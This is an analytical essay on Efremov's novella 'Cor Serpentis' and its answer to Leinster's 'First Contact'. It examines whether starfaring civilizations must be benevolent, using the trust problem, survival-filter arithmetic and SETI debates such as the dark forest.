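# Efremov's "Cor Serpentis" and the claim that starfaring civilizations must be benevolent

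## The story Efremov answered: Leinster's "First Contact"

Ivan Efremov, a Soviet palaeontologist and novelist, wrote the novella "Cor Serpentis" ("The Heart of the Serpent") in the late 1950s as an answer to Murray Leinster's "First Contact", an American story from 1945. Efremov's thesis, which the crew of a starship express in the novella, is that any civilization capable of interstellar travel must be peaceful, cooperative and communist.

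Efremov (1908–1972), often spelled Yefremov in English editions, was a scientist before he wrote fiction. *Ivan Efremov's Theory of Soviet Science Fiction* (Grebenschikov, 1972) describes how he joined a Red Army company as a boy during the civil war, lost his speech for a time after a concussion, worked as a seaman, and later travelled tens of thousands of kilometres through Siberia, Central Asia and Mongolia in search of fossils. He founded taphonomy, the study of how the remains of living things become fossils, and received a Stalin Prize for it in 1952.

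Efremov's best-known novel, *Andromeda*, ran in the magazine *Tekhnika-Molodezhi* from January to November 1957 and appeared as a book in 1958. In *Ivan Efremov's Andromeda Nebula*, Chumarova (2015) treats it as the turning point of Soviet science fiction. Until then Soviet writers had set their stories within about a century of the present and filled them with inventions. In the looser years after Khrushchev's denunciation of Stalin, Efremov described a far-off communist Earth with one nation, one language and no central political power. That Earth belongs to the Great Circle, a union of inhabited planets that share discoveries, history and art but have no commercial ties. "Cor Serpentis" is set in the same future.

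Grebenschikov and the SF Encyclopedia entry *Yefremov, Ivan* date the novella to 1959, which is better supported than Chumarova's date of 1958. The Foreign Languages Publishing House in Moscow published R. Prokofieva's English translation in 1961 as the title story of an anthology. Collier Books of New York reissued the anthology in 1962 as *More Soviet Science Fiction*, by Yefremov, Dnieprov and colleagues, with a new introduction by Isaac Asimov.

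Asimov had guessed in an earlier volume that Soviet writers would have trouble with stories about possible societies, as opposed to stories about gadgets, because such stories so easily become criticism of the writer's own society. Efremov and his colleagues changed his mind. Asimov explained that an author who imagines a society starts from "What if", "If only" (which yields a utopia) or "If this goes on" (which usually yields a warning). The Soviet authors combined the last two by writing that the present course, if it goes on, will lead to the ideal society, which allowed them to produce utopias with official approval. Asimov thought Efremov's novella was the clearest example.

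He suspected that somebody had picked the stories with care, but he did not dismiss it as propaganda for export. He wanted to believe that Soviet citizens would really welcome a reign of love, and he closed by wishing that each side could believe the other wanted peace, a belief whose absence is the basis of Leinster's plot.

Efremov's astronauts take historical materialism for granted, having learned it at school as plain fact. This Marxist theory holds that the way a society produces its goods shapes its classes, institutions and ideas, and that class conflict drives it from slavery through feudalism and capitalism to a classless communism. Moot Ang, the captain, tells the crew that a privileged group will always try to hold back progress to keep its privileges, that the people beneath it will always resist, and that the belief in eternal war grew out of this struggle. On this view, war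 belongs to a stage of development and ends when a society moves past that stage. When Kari Ram, the ship's navigator, admits that he is afraid of what strangers in space might do, he wonders whether his fear is only an atavism from the age of capitalism.

### Two ships in the Crab Nebula

The American story, Leinster's *First Contact*, contains no theory of history. Printed in *Astounding Science Fiction* in May 1945, it follows a survey ship, the *Llanvabon*, sent four thousand light-years from Earth to study a double star inside the Crab Nebula. An alarm goes off because someone is sweeping the ship with a locator beam, and the skipper is certain they aren't human. He orders his men to the blasters, beams that clear meteorites from the ship's path but can also serve as guns. Then he has them prepare every star map on board for instant destruction.

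Tommy Dort, a young photographer on the scientific staff, asks whether the strangers will be friendly. The skipper says they might be, and he would like nothing better, since a new civilization would stimulate humanity's own. But he will not let them find out where Earth is, because they might come to trade or to attack with a battle fleet, and nobody on Earth would know which to expect. He adds that people had argued about first contact for years without considering a meeting in deep space where neither side knows the other's home. Each crew therefore considers keeping its home's location secret more important than its own survival.

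The aliens are very careful. Their black ship stops about twenty miles away, releases a small robot with a viewing screen, and withdraws, so that the two crews can talk without either risking its ship. Tommy admires the move and remarks that the aliens must think much as humans do. The two sides soon share a code of a couple of thousand words. When the skipper opens with courtesies about friendship between the races, the alien captain replies that this is all very well, but asks whether anyone can see a way for both ships to get home alive. He can't, and it seems to him that one crew will have to die.

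His reasons are that a ship in overdrive (Leinster's faster-than-light travel) leaves a field that a pursuer can follow, and that neither crew knows which ship is faster. A crew that ran for home might lead the other there. Fighting would not fully solve the problem either.

| The human crew's choice | If the aliens want peace | If the aliens want conquest |
|---|---|---|
| Trust them and go home | Both races learn of each other and can begin to trade | The aliens may follow, then bring a fleet to an Earth that suspects nothing |
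| Fight and win | The men kill a crew that meant no harm, and Earth sends warships to hunt for its planet | Earth has its warning but does not know where the enemy lives |
| Fight and lose | Earth stays hidden but hears nothing, while the aliens' government takes fright and starts to search | The same, with an enemy who needed no persuading |

The aliens face the same choices. The trust problem is that two parties who may both want peace cannot verify each other's intentions, and misplaced trust could be fatal. Both captains fear a surprise attack on their home planet above all else, so they choose the course whose worst outcome they can best bear and get ready to fight. The humans rig their ship with atomic bombs so that, if they lose, the aliens will not be able to bring the wreck alongside and study it.

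### Why friendship does not help

Leinster carefully rules out malice as an explanation. The aliens breathe through gills, see by infrared light and talk to one another in microwaves, but Tommy finds that their minds work amazingly like human ones. Asked for a star map, he has a fake one made. The aliens send one in return, which baffles the navigators until Tommy notices that it is a mirror image of his own fake. He risks a joke through the coding machine, and the aliens understand it. He becomes real friends with one alien, whom he calls Buck for want of a pronounceable name. Leinster writes that the men feel no enmity at all, and the mood on board is like that between enemy soldiers during a truce.

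In the third week Buck tells Tommy that he is a good guy and that it is too bad they have to kill each other. Tommy asks if he can see a way out. Buck answers that there would be one if they could believe each other, and that his captain would like that too. But he says each crew would trail the other home if it got the chance, and he is sorry about it. This is probably the most honest message in the story, and it makes matters worse because Buck is confirming that the humans are right to be afraid.

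Most of what the two crews tell each other is very weak evidence because, as Leinster points out early on, anyone planning a treacherous attack would prepare for it by seeming friendly. A kind message should change the skipper's mind only to the extent that a peaceful crew would be more likely to send it than a treacherous one, and here both would send much the same message. Buck understands this. When Tommy later describes his daydream of an arrangement that would let both races learn about each other safely, Buck replies, "I like you and still won't believe you." He says Tommy would have felt the same if Buck had proposed it first. Each may be telling more of the truth than the other believes, but neither has any way to check.

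Even good evidence that the aliens are trustworthy might not be enough when the humans could lose far more than they could gain. Leinster doesn't do the calculation, but it is simple. Compared with fighting, let *G* be what the humans gain by trusting aliens who deserve it, and *L* what they lose by trusting aliens who do not. Let *p* be the chance that the aliens are treacherous. Trust is better on average only if (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pL*, which means that *p* must be smaller than *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the loss is a thousand times the gain, the skipper needs to be about 99.9 per cent sure of the aliens, and three weeks of shared jokes will not make him that sure.

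The crews learn reliable facts about each other only from things that nobody thought to conceal. The aliens never realize that their infrared sight shows they live under a red dwarf star. The humans notice, and then realize that the aliens could work out the Sun's type from human eyes in the same way. Deliberate statements do harm as often as good. Each side describes its civilization as mighty to discourage conquest, which makes it look more dangerous and a fight harder to avoid. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, in which one party's efforts to make itself safe frighten the other.

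The skipper also worries that even if both races proved they meant well and made friends, the friendship might not survive a shift in the balance of power. If the aliens had weaker weapons, they would want to improve them for their own safety, and the humans, seeing this, would crush them while they still could. If the humans were weaker, the aliens would have to crush them for the same reason.

### The exchange of ships

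Tommy finds a solution that doesn't require either crew to trust the other. The crews have agreed to exchange visits before the battle, so he and the skipper cross to the black ship while two aliens cross to the *Llanvabon*. On board, the skipper takes off his helmet and announces that the drives of their two spacesuits are now bombs, with ten pounds of sensitized fuel in each. If the aliens refuse his terms, the suits will explode and the *Llanvabon* will attack within two seconds.

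His terms are that the crews swap ships and go home. Each crew will first strip its own ship of star maps and records, dismantle its weapons and disable its tracking instruments. The two peoples can return to the nebula to meet again when the double star has completed another turn, or stay away if they are too frightened.

When the aliens hear the translation, they laugh. One lies down on the floor and kicks, and others lean against the walls and shake. The two envoys they sent to the *Llanvabon* also have explosives in their suits, and the alien captain had been about to make the same offer, with the same threat.

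The exchange works because each crew prepares the ship that the other will fly. The men do not want the aliens to have a working weapon, a tracking device or any clue to Earth, so they have every reason to clear the *Llanvabon* thoroughly, and the aliens have the same reason to clear their ship. A crew that cheated would be arming its rival, so neither has to rely on the other's promise to disarm. Somebody might still carry a detector across to his new ship and use it to follow the old one, so a joint party checks that the crews have smashed all the detectors and left them where they were. For three days, while the two crews teach each other to run the engines, men on the black ship and aliens on the *Llanvabon* stand ready to blow both vessels up. After that, neither ship can shoot or follow, and the next meeting is voluntary. The danger that made trust impossible, a fleet trailing the ship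 back to an unsuspecting Earth, is gone whether or not the aliens are honest.

Asimov attributed the solution to "the psychology of shrewd business practice". That fairly describes the terms of the exchange, since each captain gains a ship full of unfamiliar technology and the alien says the *Llanvabon* is worth more to him than his own vessel, but it leaves out the bombs, which make refusing the exchange worse than accepting it. The threat is believable because both crews already expected to fight to the death.

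Leinster makes agreement easier for his characters. The two ships are about equal in power, each crew can breathe the other's air, and both captains are reasonable men. A much stronger ship would have had less cause to bargain. The exchange also leaves the skipper's worry about an arms race in place and may even increase it, because each race can now study the other's engines. The two peoples gain a warning and some time, and their home planets are still hidden.

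Early in the story Tommy suggests that intelligence may evolve along parallel lines, and events support him. Two species from different suns arrive at the same plan, down to the explosives in the spacesuits. Because they are so alike, they share both jokes and suspicions. Tommy goes home sure that the races will get along, since he and Buck spent their last two hours together telling dirty jokes. His captain still does not know what the aliens' government will decide when the black ship's crew reports. Efremov's astronauts, by contrast, believe they can know such things about strangers before the other ship comes into view.

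## How the novella argues from starships to goodwill

Efremov begins his encounter as Leinster does, with another ship's locator beam on the screen. His ship, the *Tellur*, is the first from Earth that can jump across interstellar space, and its eight astronauts have been studying a dark carbon star about 350 light-years from home. By the time they return, seven hundred years will have passed on Earth. The captain, Moot Ang, responds to the beam by ordering his crew to landing stations, whereas Leinster's skipper manned his guns.

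The two ships pass each other at nearly the speed of light and need at least eight days to brake, turn and meet again. Before the meeting, the doctor hands out tranquillizers so that everyone will be at their best for their "cosmic brothers", and nobody readies a weapon. The captain admits he has never been so afraid of proving unequal to a task.

During the wait the astronauts gather in the ship's library and argue about who is coming. In the text that Yefremov and colleagues published the talk wanders a good deal, but it comes down to three premises:

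1. Bodies converge. Afra Devi, the ship's biologist, argues that natural selection gives every thinking being a form close to the human one, and therefore a beautiful one.
2. Minds converge. Moot Ang argues that thought mirrors the laws of the universe, which are the same everywhere, so all advanced minds share one logic and will understand one another.
3. Societies converge. Moot Ang, backed by his second-in-command, Tey Eron, argues that only a stable and united planet can build starships, and that no planet gets that far without ending capitalism and war.

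The crew conclude that the people on the other ship must be friends. Kari Ram, the navigator, objects twice before he gives in.

### Beautiful strangers with the same logic

Afra rejects the old idea, once held even by serious scientists, that a brain could develop in any sort of body. She blames religion for this error, because believers had thought that gods could take any shape. She thinks human anatomy is no accident. Most animals fit a single way of life, but humans are generalists. Their legs can run, though not constantly, and can also climb trees and rocks, and their hands can do millions of things. She says the hand turned a beast into a human being. She concludes that any species that has reached space must have an equally versatile body.

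Afra also argues that people find a form beautiful when they unconsciously recognize that it suits its purpose, which is why a horse or a powerful machine can be beautiful without looking human. She concludes that well-adapted strangers will be beautiful too: "There can be no thinking monsters, no mushroom-men, no octopus-men!" Tey asks about people with horns and trunks. Afra answers that a thinking being does not need horns, and that anyone with hands can do without a trunk. Tey concedes and is obviously proud of her.

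Efremov, a palaeontologist, had good reason to take convergence seriously, since unrelated animals often evolve similar solutions to the same problem. Afra's argument gives a reason to expect that toolmakers will have sharp senses and something to grasp with. But an octopus has both, so the argument doesn't support her conclusion that they will look human.

In the Russian article *Homo novus in the Utopian Projects of Soviet Science Fiction Writers*, Sergeev (2024) reports that the critic Darko Suvin accused Efremov of "naive anthropocentrism" in *Andromeda*. Sergeev thinks the label doesn't account for Efremov's sympathy for Eastern mysticism, but he agrees that Efremov never extended his humanism to intelligent beings unlike humans in form. The question of how to treat such beings hardly arises in "Cor Serpentis", because Afra has ruled them out and the characters use "human" for thinking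 life in general.

Kari accepts Afra's biological argument but still worries. He says the strangers might look human and beautiful yet be utterly remote in intelligence and outlook, and so might turn out to be "cruel and terrible enemies".

Moot Ang replies that at the highest stage of development all thinking beings must reach perfect mutual understanding. He argues that the mind reflects the laws of the universe, which are the same everywhere, so thought anywhere will rest on mathematical and dialectical logic. He had told the crew earlier that people first reasoned with simple mathematical logic, drawn from direct observation of nature. Once they had enough history behind them to see the whole world as a process of development, they arrived at dialectical logic, the highest stage of thought, which accounts for contradiction and historical change. He is sure that beings from two planets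 who meet in space will understand each other better than "two savage nations on a single planet".

The others murmur their approval. Afra says that agreement among many people proves an idea correct. But agreement among these eight is weak evidence, because they all learned the same history at school.

Kari asked whether aliens might be cruel, but the captain, Moot Ang, answered by discussing whether their thinking would be remote from ours. Kari had invited this by speaking as if a remote outlook would lead to cruelty. People who understand one another well have often gone to war, and understanding an enemy helps in fighting him. Moot Ang does mean more by dialectical logic than a set of rules for reasoning. He thinks a mind that has it understands history, and he would expect such a mind to see that war and class rule are obsolete. But his argument also requires that such a mind will want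 what he wants. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so this isn't guaranteed.

The captain's reply also depends on the strangers having reached "the highest stage". Kari, one of the crew, recites from his school history books that humans had begun to master matter and space while their social thinking lagged behind. The ship on the screen shows that its builders know a great deal of physics, but the captain needs his claim about societies to infer that they also have the highest kind of thought.

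### What the crew hear of "First Contact"

Kari then asks about the old theory, once believed by people of a fairly high culture, that war is inevitable even in space. The captain fetches a microfilm of "First Contact", by "an ancient American author", and the crew listen with growing impatience. Efremov's summary of the story differs from the original in several places.

| | What the crew hear | What Leinster wrote |
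|---|---|---|
| How the ships communicate | The humans decipher the aliens' language at once and intercept their thoughts | The two crews work out an artificial code together |
| The alien captain's main concern | To escape without risking his own life or destroying the other ship | To protect his race, even if he has to fight to the death |
| Feelings between the crews | Mutual assurances and mutual distrust | The same distrust, along with jokes, sympathy and a real friendship |
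| The exchange of ships | The humans impose it by ultimatum, and the alien captain accepts | The aliens have hidden the same explosives and were about to make the same offer |
| The parting | The ships hurry away from each other | The alien captain hopes to meet the humans there again |

The summary is fair on one important point, Efremov's complaint that the characters can imagine only trade or war. Leinster does write that when different human cultures meet, one must usually submit or there is war. But the summary omits the friendship between Tommy Dort and Buck, which matters because it shows that suspicion does not require hostility. It also omits the joke that both sides made the same plan, which shows the reader that the situation has forced two decent crews into the same position. Without the joke, a man with a bomb gets his way, and the deadlock looks like a defect in the people.

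The astronauts' main criticism is that the story is an anachronism. They argue that a ship that can travel four thousand light-years must belong to a later age than theirs, but its crew think like people under capitalism. Yas Tin, the engineer, whose hobby is linguistics, adds that the characters have English names. On his Earth, English died out long ago, and the first world language grew from Sanskrit, which scholars had revived for translation machines because of its logical structure. The detail about English is a good joke at the expense of American science fiction. But the criticism about psychology assumes, without proof, that people who can build such ships cannot think like the men of the *Llanvabon*.

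The novella takes its title from Captain Moot Ang's metaphor for the ideology of endless war. On the outward journey the *Tellur* passed Cor Serpentis, Latin for "heart of the serpent," an orange star in the constellation Serpens, and he reminds the crew of its sinister glow. He compares the ideology, which he traces to class rule, to a serpent that strikes because it cannot do otherwise. He likens the serpent's heart to writings that defended capitalism and declared war inevitable, such as the one he has just read to the crew.

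This treats uncertainty about the aliens as a symptom of capitalist psychology. Leinster's skipper cannot rule out war with the aliens, but he does not think it is inevitable. A captain from a classless society would be in the same position if he did not know what sort of society the aliens came from. To rule out war, Moot Ang has to know something about the strangers, which he cannot learn by curing his own crew of their fears.

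### "That is out of the question"

Kari, who has just called himself the most serpentine person on board, sees this and makes the best objection in the novella. He says everybody knows of planets where atomic war wiped out all life before the inhabitants could build a new society. Earth barely escaped the same fate, he argues, because if the first socialist state had not appeared in Russia, fascism would have prevailed and plunged the world into nuclear wars. He asks whether the people on the other ship might still have that danger ahead of them.

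"That is out of the question," Moot Ang replies. He argues by analogy with evolution that humans could develop only in a fairly stable environment, because global cataclysms would have prevented any reasoning being from emerging. In the same way, he says, a society can build starships only after it has stabilized living conditions for all of humanity and ended the wars that accompany capitalism. Whoever is coming must therefore have passed the danger point. Tey adds that people cannot conquer space until each individual feels responsible for everyone else. Kari, now persuaded, says that humanity harnessed nature on a cosmic scale only after reaching the highest stage of communism, and that the same must hold for any other race.

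The reply addresses the question by offering a reason why nobody still in the dangerous period could have come so far, but the reason is weak. The analogy shows at most that starflight needs stability, and Moot Ang adds peace and communism himself. A few pages earlier, Efremov describes the evolution of intelligence as a long and bitter struggle in which predators ate their prey and males killed one another over females. All that violence happened in the stable environment that Moot Ang has in mind.

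Kari's dead planets would have given Moot Ang a better argument. They suggest a survival filter, in which warlike civilizations destroy themselves before they can reach the stars, so only peaceful ones arrive. Earth's narrow escape is consistent with this argument. Moot Ang would need to believe only that every civilization able to send a starship has already become peaceful, not that every civilization eventually does.

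Moot Ang's certainty is still in tension with the history that Kari recounts. The captain thinks social progress is bound to come, and in an earlier scene he reflects that in past ages only the most clear-minded could foresee "the inevitable coming of something better". Kari, however, makes Earth's survival depend on a revolution in one country. If that revolution might have failed, historical necessity does not guarantee that the strangers are benevolent, and the argument depends entirely on the survival filter eliminating every civilization that takes the other path. Kari assumes that a fascist Earth would have burned in nuclear wars, and nobody asks what would have happened if it had kept order at home and gone on building spaceships. In the history the crew learned at school, humanity even entered space before capitalism ended. Moot Ang therefore has to suppose that the dangerous period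 always ends somewhere between the first spaceflights and the first starship. The novella cannot show whether real civilizations are likely to follow that pattern.

Efremov and Leinster disagree about this claim about societies, though Leinster grants much of the rest. His aliens are "extraordinarily manlike", with two sexes and families, and they think much as humans do. His crews still reach a deadlock because neither can offer evidence that a treacherous people could not fake. If Moot Ang is right about societies, the strangers' ship is that evidence, because only a peaceful people could have built it. The strangers can draw the same conclusion about the *Tellur*, so neither crew needs bombs to solve the trust problem.

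If the captain, like the skipper, stands to lose a thousand times what he could gain, he can accept only about one chance in a thousand that his theory is wrong and the strangers are dangerous. An analogy with evolution does not justify that much confidence.

Even a sound version of the argument would prove only that the strangers have stopped fighting among themselves, not that they are benevolent in the sense of feeling active goodwill towards outsiders. The claims about bodies and minds do help support that further conclusion. If strangers look and think like people, then a society that feels responsible for all people has a reason to include them. Moot Ang calls his ship a clean hand that humanity holds out to the stars. He expects to clasp others just as clean, and the younger astronauts cheer.

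### The people who breathe fluorine

The strangers arrive in a white ship, wearing spacesuits with humped backs and spiny helmets like seashells. They set up a screen on their hull that shows a figure breathing and then a diagram of atoms. By counting electrons, the astronauts identify carbon, nitrogen and hydrogen, but where Earth's diagram would have oxygen, with eight electrons, the strangers' has fluorine, with nine. The strangers breathe fluorine, which would kill a human, and oxygen would be just as deadly to them. Their captain signals that the crews should put up a wall, and the *Tellur*'s crew cast a sheet of clear plastic for their end of the passage between the ships.

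While the two crews work together outside to join the passage, dark glass hides the strangers' faces. The humans still feel that the eyes examining them are friendly, a feeling Leinster's skipper would not have trusted much.

Inside, Afra turns out to be right. The strangers have grey skin and enormous slanting eyes, but their bodies are close to human and the astronauts find them beautiful. A man and a woman from each crew undress and stand hand in hand at the partition. Without having exchanged a word with the strangers, Taina Dan, the ship's chemist, decides that people so beautiful and clever must know what love is. The captain, who hasn't spoken with them either, agrees and takes this to mean that they will understand humans in everything.

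The next meeting opens with star maps but is soon cut short. Another white ship calls the strangers away, and they can stay for only one more Earth day. Both crews work frantically, trading textbooks, recordings and mineral samples. Near the end Tey and Kari, staggering with exhaustion, bring in the charts that trace the *Tellur*'s course from the Sun, though one of them had feared meeting cruel and terrible enemies. Leinster's crews were ready to die to keep such charts from each other.

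The strangers hand over the routes of both their ships. They also mark five stars that have planets with oxygen, two of them home to peoples with spaceships. The astronauts are overjoyed, since they now know how to reach other people who breathe as they do. Nobody remarks that the strangers have revealed the locations of peoples who were not consulted. This does no harm if all spacefaring societies are benevolent, but if Moot Ang is wrong about even one of them, a careless friend could expose several worlds to it at once.

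The meeting is limited as a demonstration because Efremov decides how his strangers behave. He also makes friendship easy for them. Leinster's skipper feared that the aliens would want to conquer Earth because they could live very well there. Efremov's fluorine people could not survive on Earth for a minute, and humans have no use for seas of hydrofluoric acid. This difference removes one of the main reasons for conquest, so the story does not test whether communism would overcome it. A harder test would be a meeting between two classless societies that both need the same planet.

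Efremov uses the fluorine to make the meeting sad. The astronauts estimate that oxygen is two hundred thousand times as common in the universe as fluorine, so they can expect to find many more worlds like their own. The strangers have probably searched for a long time and met only people whose air would kill them. When the ships part, a woman from the white ship throws herself against the partition with her arms wide, and Afra, in tears, does the same on her side.

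Afra then calls the strangers back. She draws the spiral chains of heredity and a diagram of human metabolism, crosses out the fluorine atom and puts an oxygen atom in its place. She proposes altering the strangers' heredity so that they could live on oxygen and keep all their other characteristics. Efremov admits that even seven centuries of research would hardly bring this closer, though several planets working together might manage it. The plan goes well beyond peace, since Afra is offering a people she has just met a share in every world where humans can live. But the strangers would have to do all the changing, and at this stage they can reply only with gestures.

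Their captain studies the sketch, raises his interlocked hands above his forehead and bows low. Afra looks into his eyes and thinks she sees that he shares her hopes. Efremov wonders whether she is seeing only her own thoughts reflected, then decides that the strangers seem to have as much faith in reason as the people of Earth.

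## Does reaching the stars select for peaceful civilizations?

The survival filter does not depend on Marx's theory of history, since a warlike people could destroy itself whether or not that theory is true. The American astronomer Carl Sagan reached much the same conclusion without any theory of class, arguing in *Cosmos* (1980) that a civilization far older than humanity's must have learned to live with itself and with others. He suspected that people who fear alien invaders are projecting humanity's own record onto aliens.

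This version of the filter is a claim about how many civilizations of each kind survive, so simple arithmetic can show how much it would prove.

### How selective the filter must be

In an invented example, peaceful and warlike civilizations start out equally common, but 20% of the peaceful ones reach the stars and only 2% of the warlike ones do. Out of a thousand of each, 200 peaceful civilizations and 20 warlike ones do so. A crew met at random then has a 200/220 chance, or about 91%, of being peaceful.

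This filter stops 98% of warlike civilizations, but it would not satisfy Leinster's skipper. Trust is worthwhile on average only if the loss from a wrong guess is less than ten times the gain from a right one, and he is risking Earth for some trade and new ideas. In the table, the peaceful rate stays at 20% while the warlike rate falls.

| Warlike civilizations that reach the stars | Chance that a crew is peaceful | Trust pays if the loss is less than |
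|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90.9% | 10 times the gain |
| 0.2% | 99.0% | 100 times the gain |
| 0.02% | 99.9% | 1,000 times the gain |
| None | 100% | Any multiple of the gain |

Only the bottom row of the table would justify Moot Ang's certainty.

The result depends on the ratio between the two survival rates. If 2% of peaceful civilizations and 0.2% of warlike ones survived, the answer would still be 10/11. So Kari Ram's dead planets support the captain's argument only if peaceful civilizations survive much more often than warlike ones, which we can't learn from counting ruins. The starting numbers also matter, because if warlike civilizations were initially ten times as common, the filter in the example would only make the odds even.

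A crew met in space is also not a fair sample of civilizations. If warlike peoples sent out ten ships for every one that peaceful peoples sent, the odds would again be even. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) makes a similar argument about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humanity has found no sign of other civilizations. It disputes the proposal that advanced civilizations choose not to expand, on the grounds that they need not share values and that artificial intelligence may sharpen their differences. A single old civilization that expanded could seed a large region over millions of years. Efremov's thesis has the same weakness, because it allows no exceptions and even a few could have large effects.

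The chance of meeting a civilization that isn't peaceful also grows with each new contact. If Earth's ships met crews from ten separate civilizations, each with a 10/11 chance of being peaceful, the chance that all ten were peaceful would be about 39%.

### Missiles and starships

The start of the space age is the obvious counterexample, because two hostile states got into space partly by preparing to destroy each other. In October 1957, while a magazine was still serializing *Andromeda*, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik on a version of the R-7, a rocket its engineers had designed to carry a hydrogen bomb to America. The first American satellite went up a few months later on a rocket developed from the Redstone missile.

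Efremov could reply that he was writing about interstellar flight. His characters know that people entered space under capitalism, but a starship is a much bigger and more dangerous undertaking than a satellite. A thousand-tonne ship moving at nine-tenths of the speed of light has as much energy as about 28 million one-megaton bombs. A civilization that can launch such a ship could also wreck its own planet with it, and must have found a way to keep anyone from doing so. This is probably the best reason to believe in some kind of filter.

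But the filter may weaken before a civilization reaches the stars. A warlike civilization confined to one planet can destroy itself in a single war. Once it has settled several planets, it might survive a war that ruined one of them and go on to build starships. The reply about interstellar flight therefore assumes that the fatal war comes while everyone still lives on one planet.

The filter might also select for something other than peace. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026), which discusses the idea that some obstacle stops nearly all life before it spreads among the stars, describes nuclear self-destruction as a very human-centred assumption. It suggests that birth rates might fall below replacement as civilizations grow richer, until they die out quietly or have too few people to maintain their technology. That danger would threaten a contented, peaceful society at least as much as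 a militarized one. The filter might also select for careful use of resources. According to the model in *Deforestation and world population sustainability* (2020), very few civilizations would spread through their own solar system before exhausting what they live on. A thrifty tyranny would be more likely to pass that test than a wasteful democracy.

### Peace at home and goodwill abroad

Even a perfect survival filter would remove only civilizations that destroy themselves in war. A civilization could avoid that by abolishing the causes of war, or because one power conquered the planet and disarmed everyone else. Such an empire could stay orderly for thousands of years, and it would have no reason to treat strangers as it treated its loyal citizens.

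A society that has never met outsiders has never suffered any consequences for being cruel to them, so before the first meeting, a people that would enslave strangers has the same chance of survival as one that would welcome them. The filter therefore cannot have selected for how a society treats outsiders.

Peaceful starfarers might also not be interested in contact. Tenyakova, in the Russian article *The Theme of Extraterrestrial Civilizations in Russian Science Fiction*, quotes the writer V. Komarov on a calculation by L. V. Leskov. Leskov estimated that if civilizations were about a hundred light-years apart, a union of them would work best with roughly a thousand members. Komarov concluded that such a union would be unlikely to advertise itself. Its members could be peaceful but lack the benevolence that Efremov's astronauts expect.

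Even if every starfaring people is peaceful and benevolent, two crews could still fight. In the invented example, if each crew thinks the loss from misplaced trust would be a hundred times the gain from trust, each will decide that a 91% chance that the other is peaceful is too low and prepare to shoot. To avoid this, each crew needs to know that the filter lets nobody dangerous through, and that the other crew knows it too. Otherwise Moot Ang might be certain that the strangers are kind and still have to fear that they will fire on him out of fright.

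As a prediction about who is out there, the survival filter doesn't depend on Marx's theory of history. But it solves the trust problem only if the strangers believe in it too. Efremov meets this condition by claiming that minds converge, which would lead the strangers to the same theory of history.

### What scientists have argued

Scientists who write about extraterrestrial intelligence have made Efremov's case in milder terms. In *Too Damned Quiet?* (2011), Kent describes a common argument that any species able to attempt interstellar travel will surely have learned to value cooperation and respect other cultures. On this view, it would not destroy an irreplaceable culture, out of self-interest if not morality. Kent would like to believe this, but he thinks the last few thousand years on Earth give it little support. Life everywhere has presumably evolved to compete for scarce resources,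 and he expects any species that controls a great deal to have kept a strong urge to survive and reproduce. He allows that enlightened self-interest might still prevail.

Korhonen, in *MAD with Aliens?* (2013), gives a reason for optimism that does not depend on anyone's character. A civilization capable of large-scale interstellar voyages must be able to meet most of its material needs aboard its ships by recycling. It would have plenty of room, and it could usually gain more by trading with a weaker species than by attacking it. Korhonen concludes that such a civilization would have little to gain from destroying a people without starships. This argument is better than Moot Ang's because it applies to empires as well as utopias, but it deals with greed, whereas Leinster's two crews prepared to fight out of fear.

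Fast travel may even give peaceful people new reasons to be afraid. Time passes slowly aboard a ship moving close to the speed of light, so the rest of the galaxy seems to develop very quickly, as Earth does during the *Tellur*'s voyage. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) applies this to whole civilizations that live at such speeds. From the travellers' point of view, dangerous rivals could arise almost overnight, and they could damage a ship just by scattering matter in its path. This would give the travellers a strong motive to hide, and also a motive for what the paper calls the Berserker strategy, sending out probes to neutralize possible enemies before they become a threat.

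The hiding strategy is usually called the "dark forest", after a novel by the Chinese writer Liu Cixin. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to detect alien technology, explains the reasoning when it discusses whether humanity should send messages into space, as people have occasionally done since a transmission to Venus in 1962. Nobody knows whether whoever receives them would be benevolent or malevolent. If the possible loss is annihilation, and that outweighs any benefit, the best strategy is to remain undetected. The review also describes the psychologist Douglas Vakoch's argument for transmitting, that others may be waiting for an explicit greeting before they reply.

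The conclusion in favour of silence follows from the assumption about losses, as it does in the table above, and is not evidence that hostile civilizations exist. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (2026) lists which civilizations appear in a published set of dark forest games, which makes it easier to see how much such models assume. Two of the games contain only Earth and Trisolaris, the alien world of Liu's novels. In another, the risk that a third civilization will attack Earth appears only as a payoff of zero. In a game about deterrence, revealing both planets' positions leads to their annihilation by an unnamed party that is not one of the players. The modellers assumed the danger from the start, much as Efremov assumed friendship.

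*A Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2005) goes further and asserts that aggressive advanced civilizations must exist, and that all the others therefore camouflage their planets. It treats the absence of attacks on Earth as a possible clue that a peaceful civilization is protecting it. This is a very weak clue, because Earth would also have gone unattacked if nobody had ever noticed it.

Caballero (2022), in *Estimating the prevalence of malicious extraterrestrial civilizations*, estimated how likely humanity would be to invade an inhabited planet once it could travel to nearby stars and had become a Type 1 civilization, one that commands roughly the energy available on its home planet. He extrapolated from the invasions of the past century, the military strength of the countries involved and the growth of world energy use. He estimated that if humanity messaged an inhabited planet, the chance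 of its civilization invading Earth would be one hundredth of the chance of a planet-killing asteroid hitting Earth.

The figure is reassuring, but it comes from one species over one century, and Caballero assumes that states would invade planets for roughly the reasons they invade neighbours. Efremov would have objected that class societies carried out most of those invasions. If he was right, the estimate is too high for starfarers, though even this optimistic model gives a rate above zero.

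### The fugitives who reached Tormans

Efremov himself later imagined an exception. His novel *The Hour of the Bull*, serialized in magazines from 1968 and published as a book in 1970, is set in the same future as "Cor Serpentis". In it, an expedition from communist Earth travels to Tormans, a planet whose human population lives under an oppressive government.

The novel opens in a classroom more than a century after the expedition. A boy called Kimi asks whether every society must either become communist or perish. The teacher says Kimi has put it wrongly. Some planets reached communism quickly and easily, while others destroyed themselves. On others, war threw people back into poverty and savagery several times before they recovered. When Kimi asks if communism was still inevitable on those planets, the teacher answers, "Of course!" Kimi then asks about peoples who reached a high level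 of technology and neither became communist nor died. The class knows of one, Tormans. Asked how many more there are, the teacher smiles a little helplessly and says he would have to look it up.

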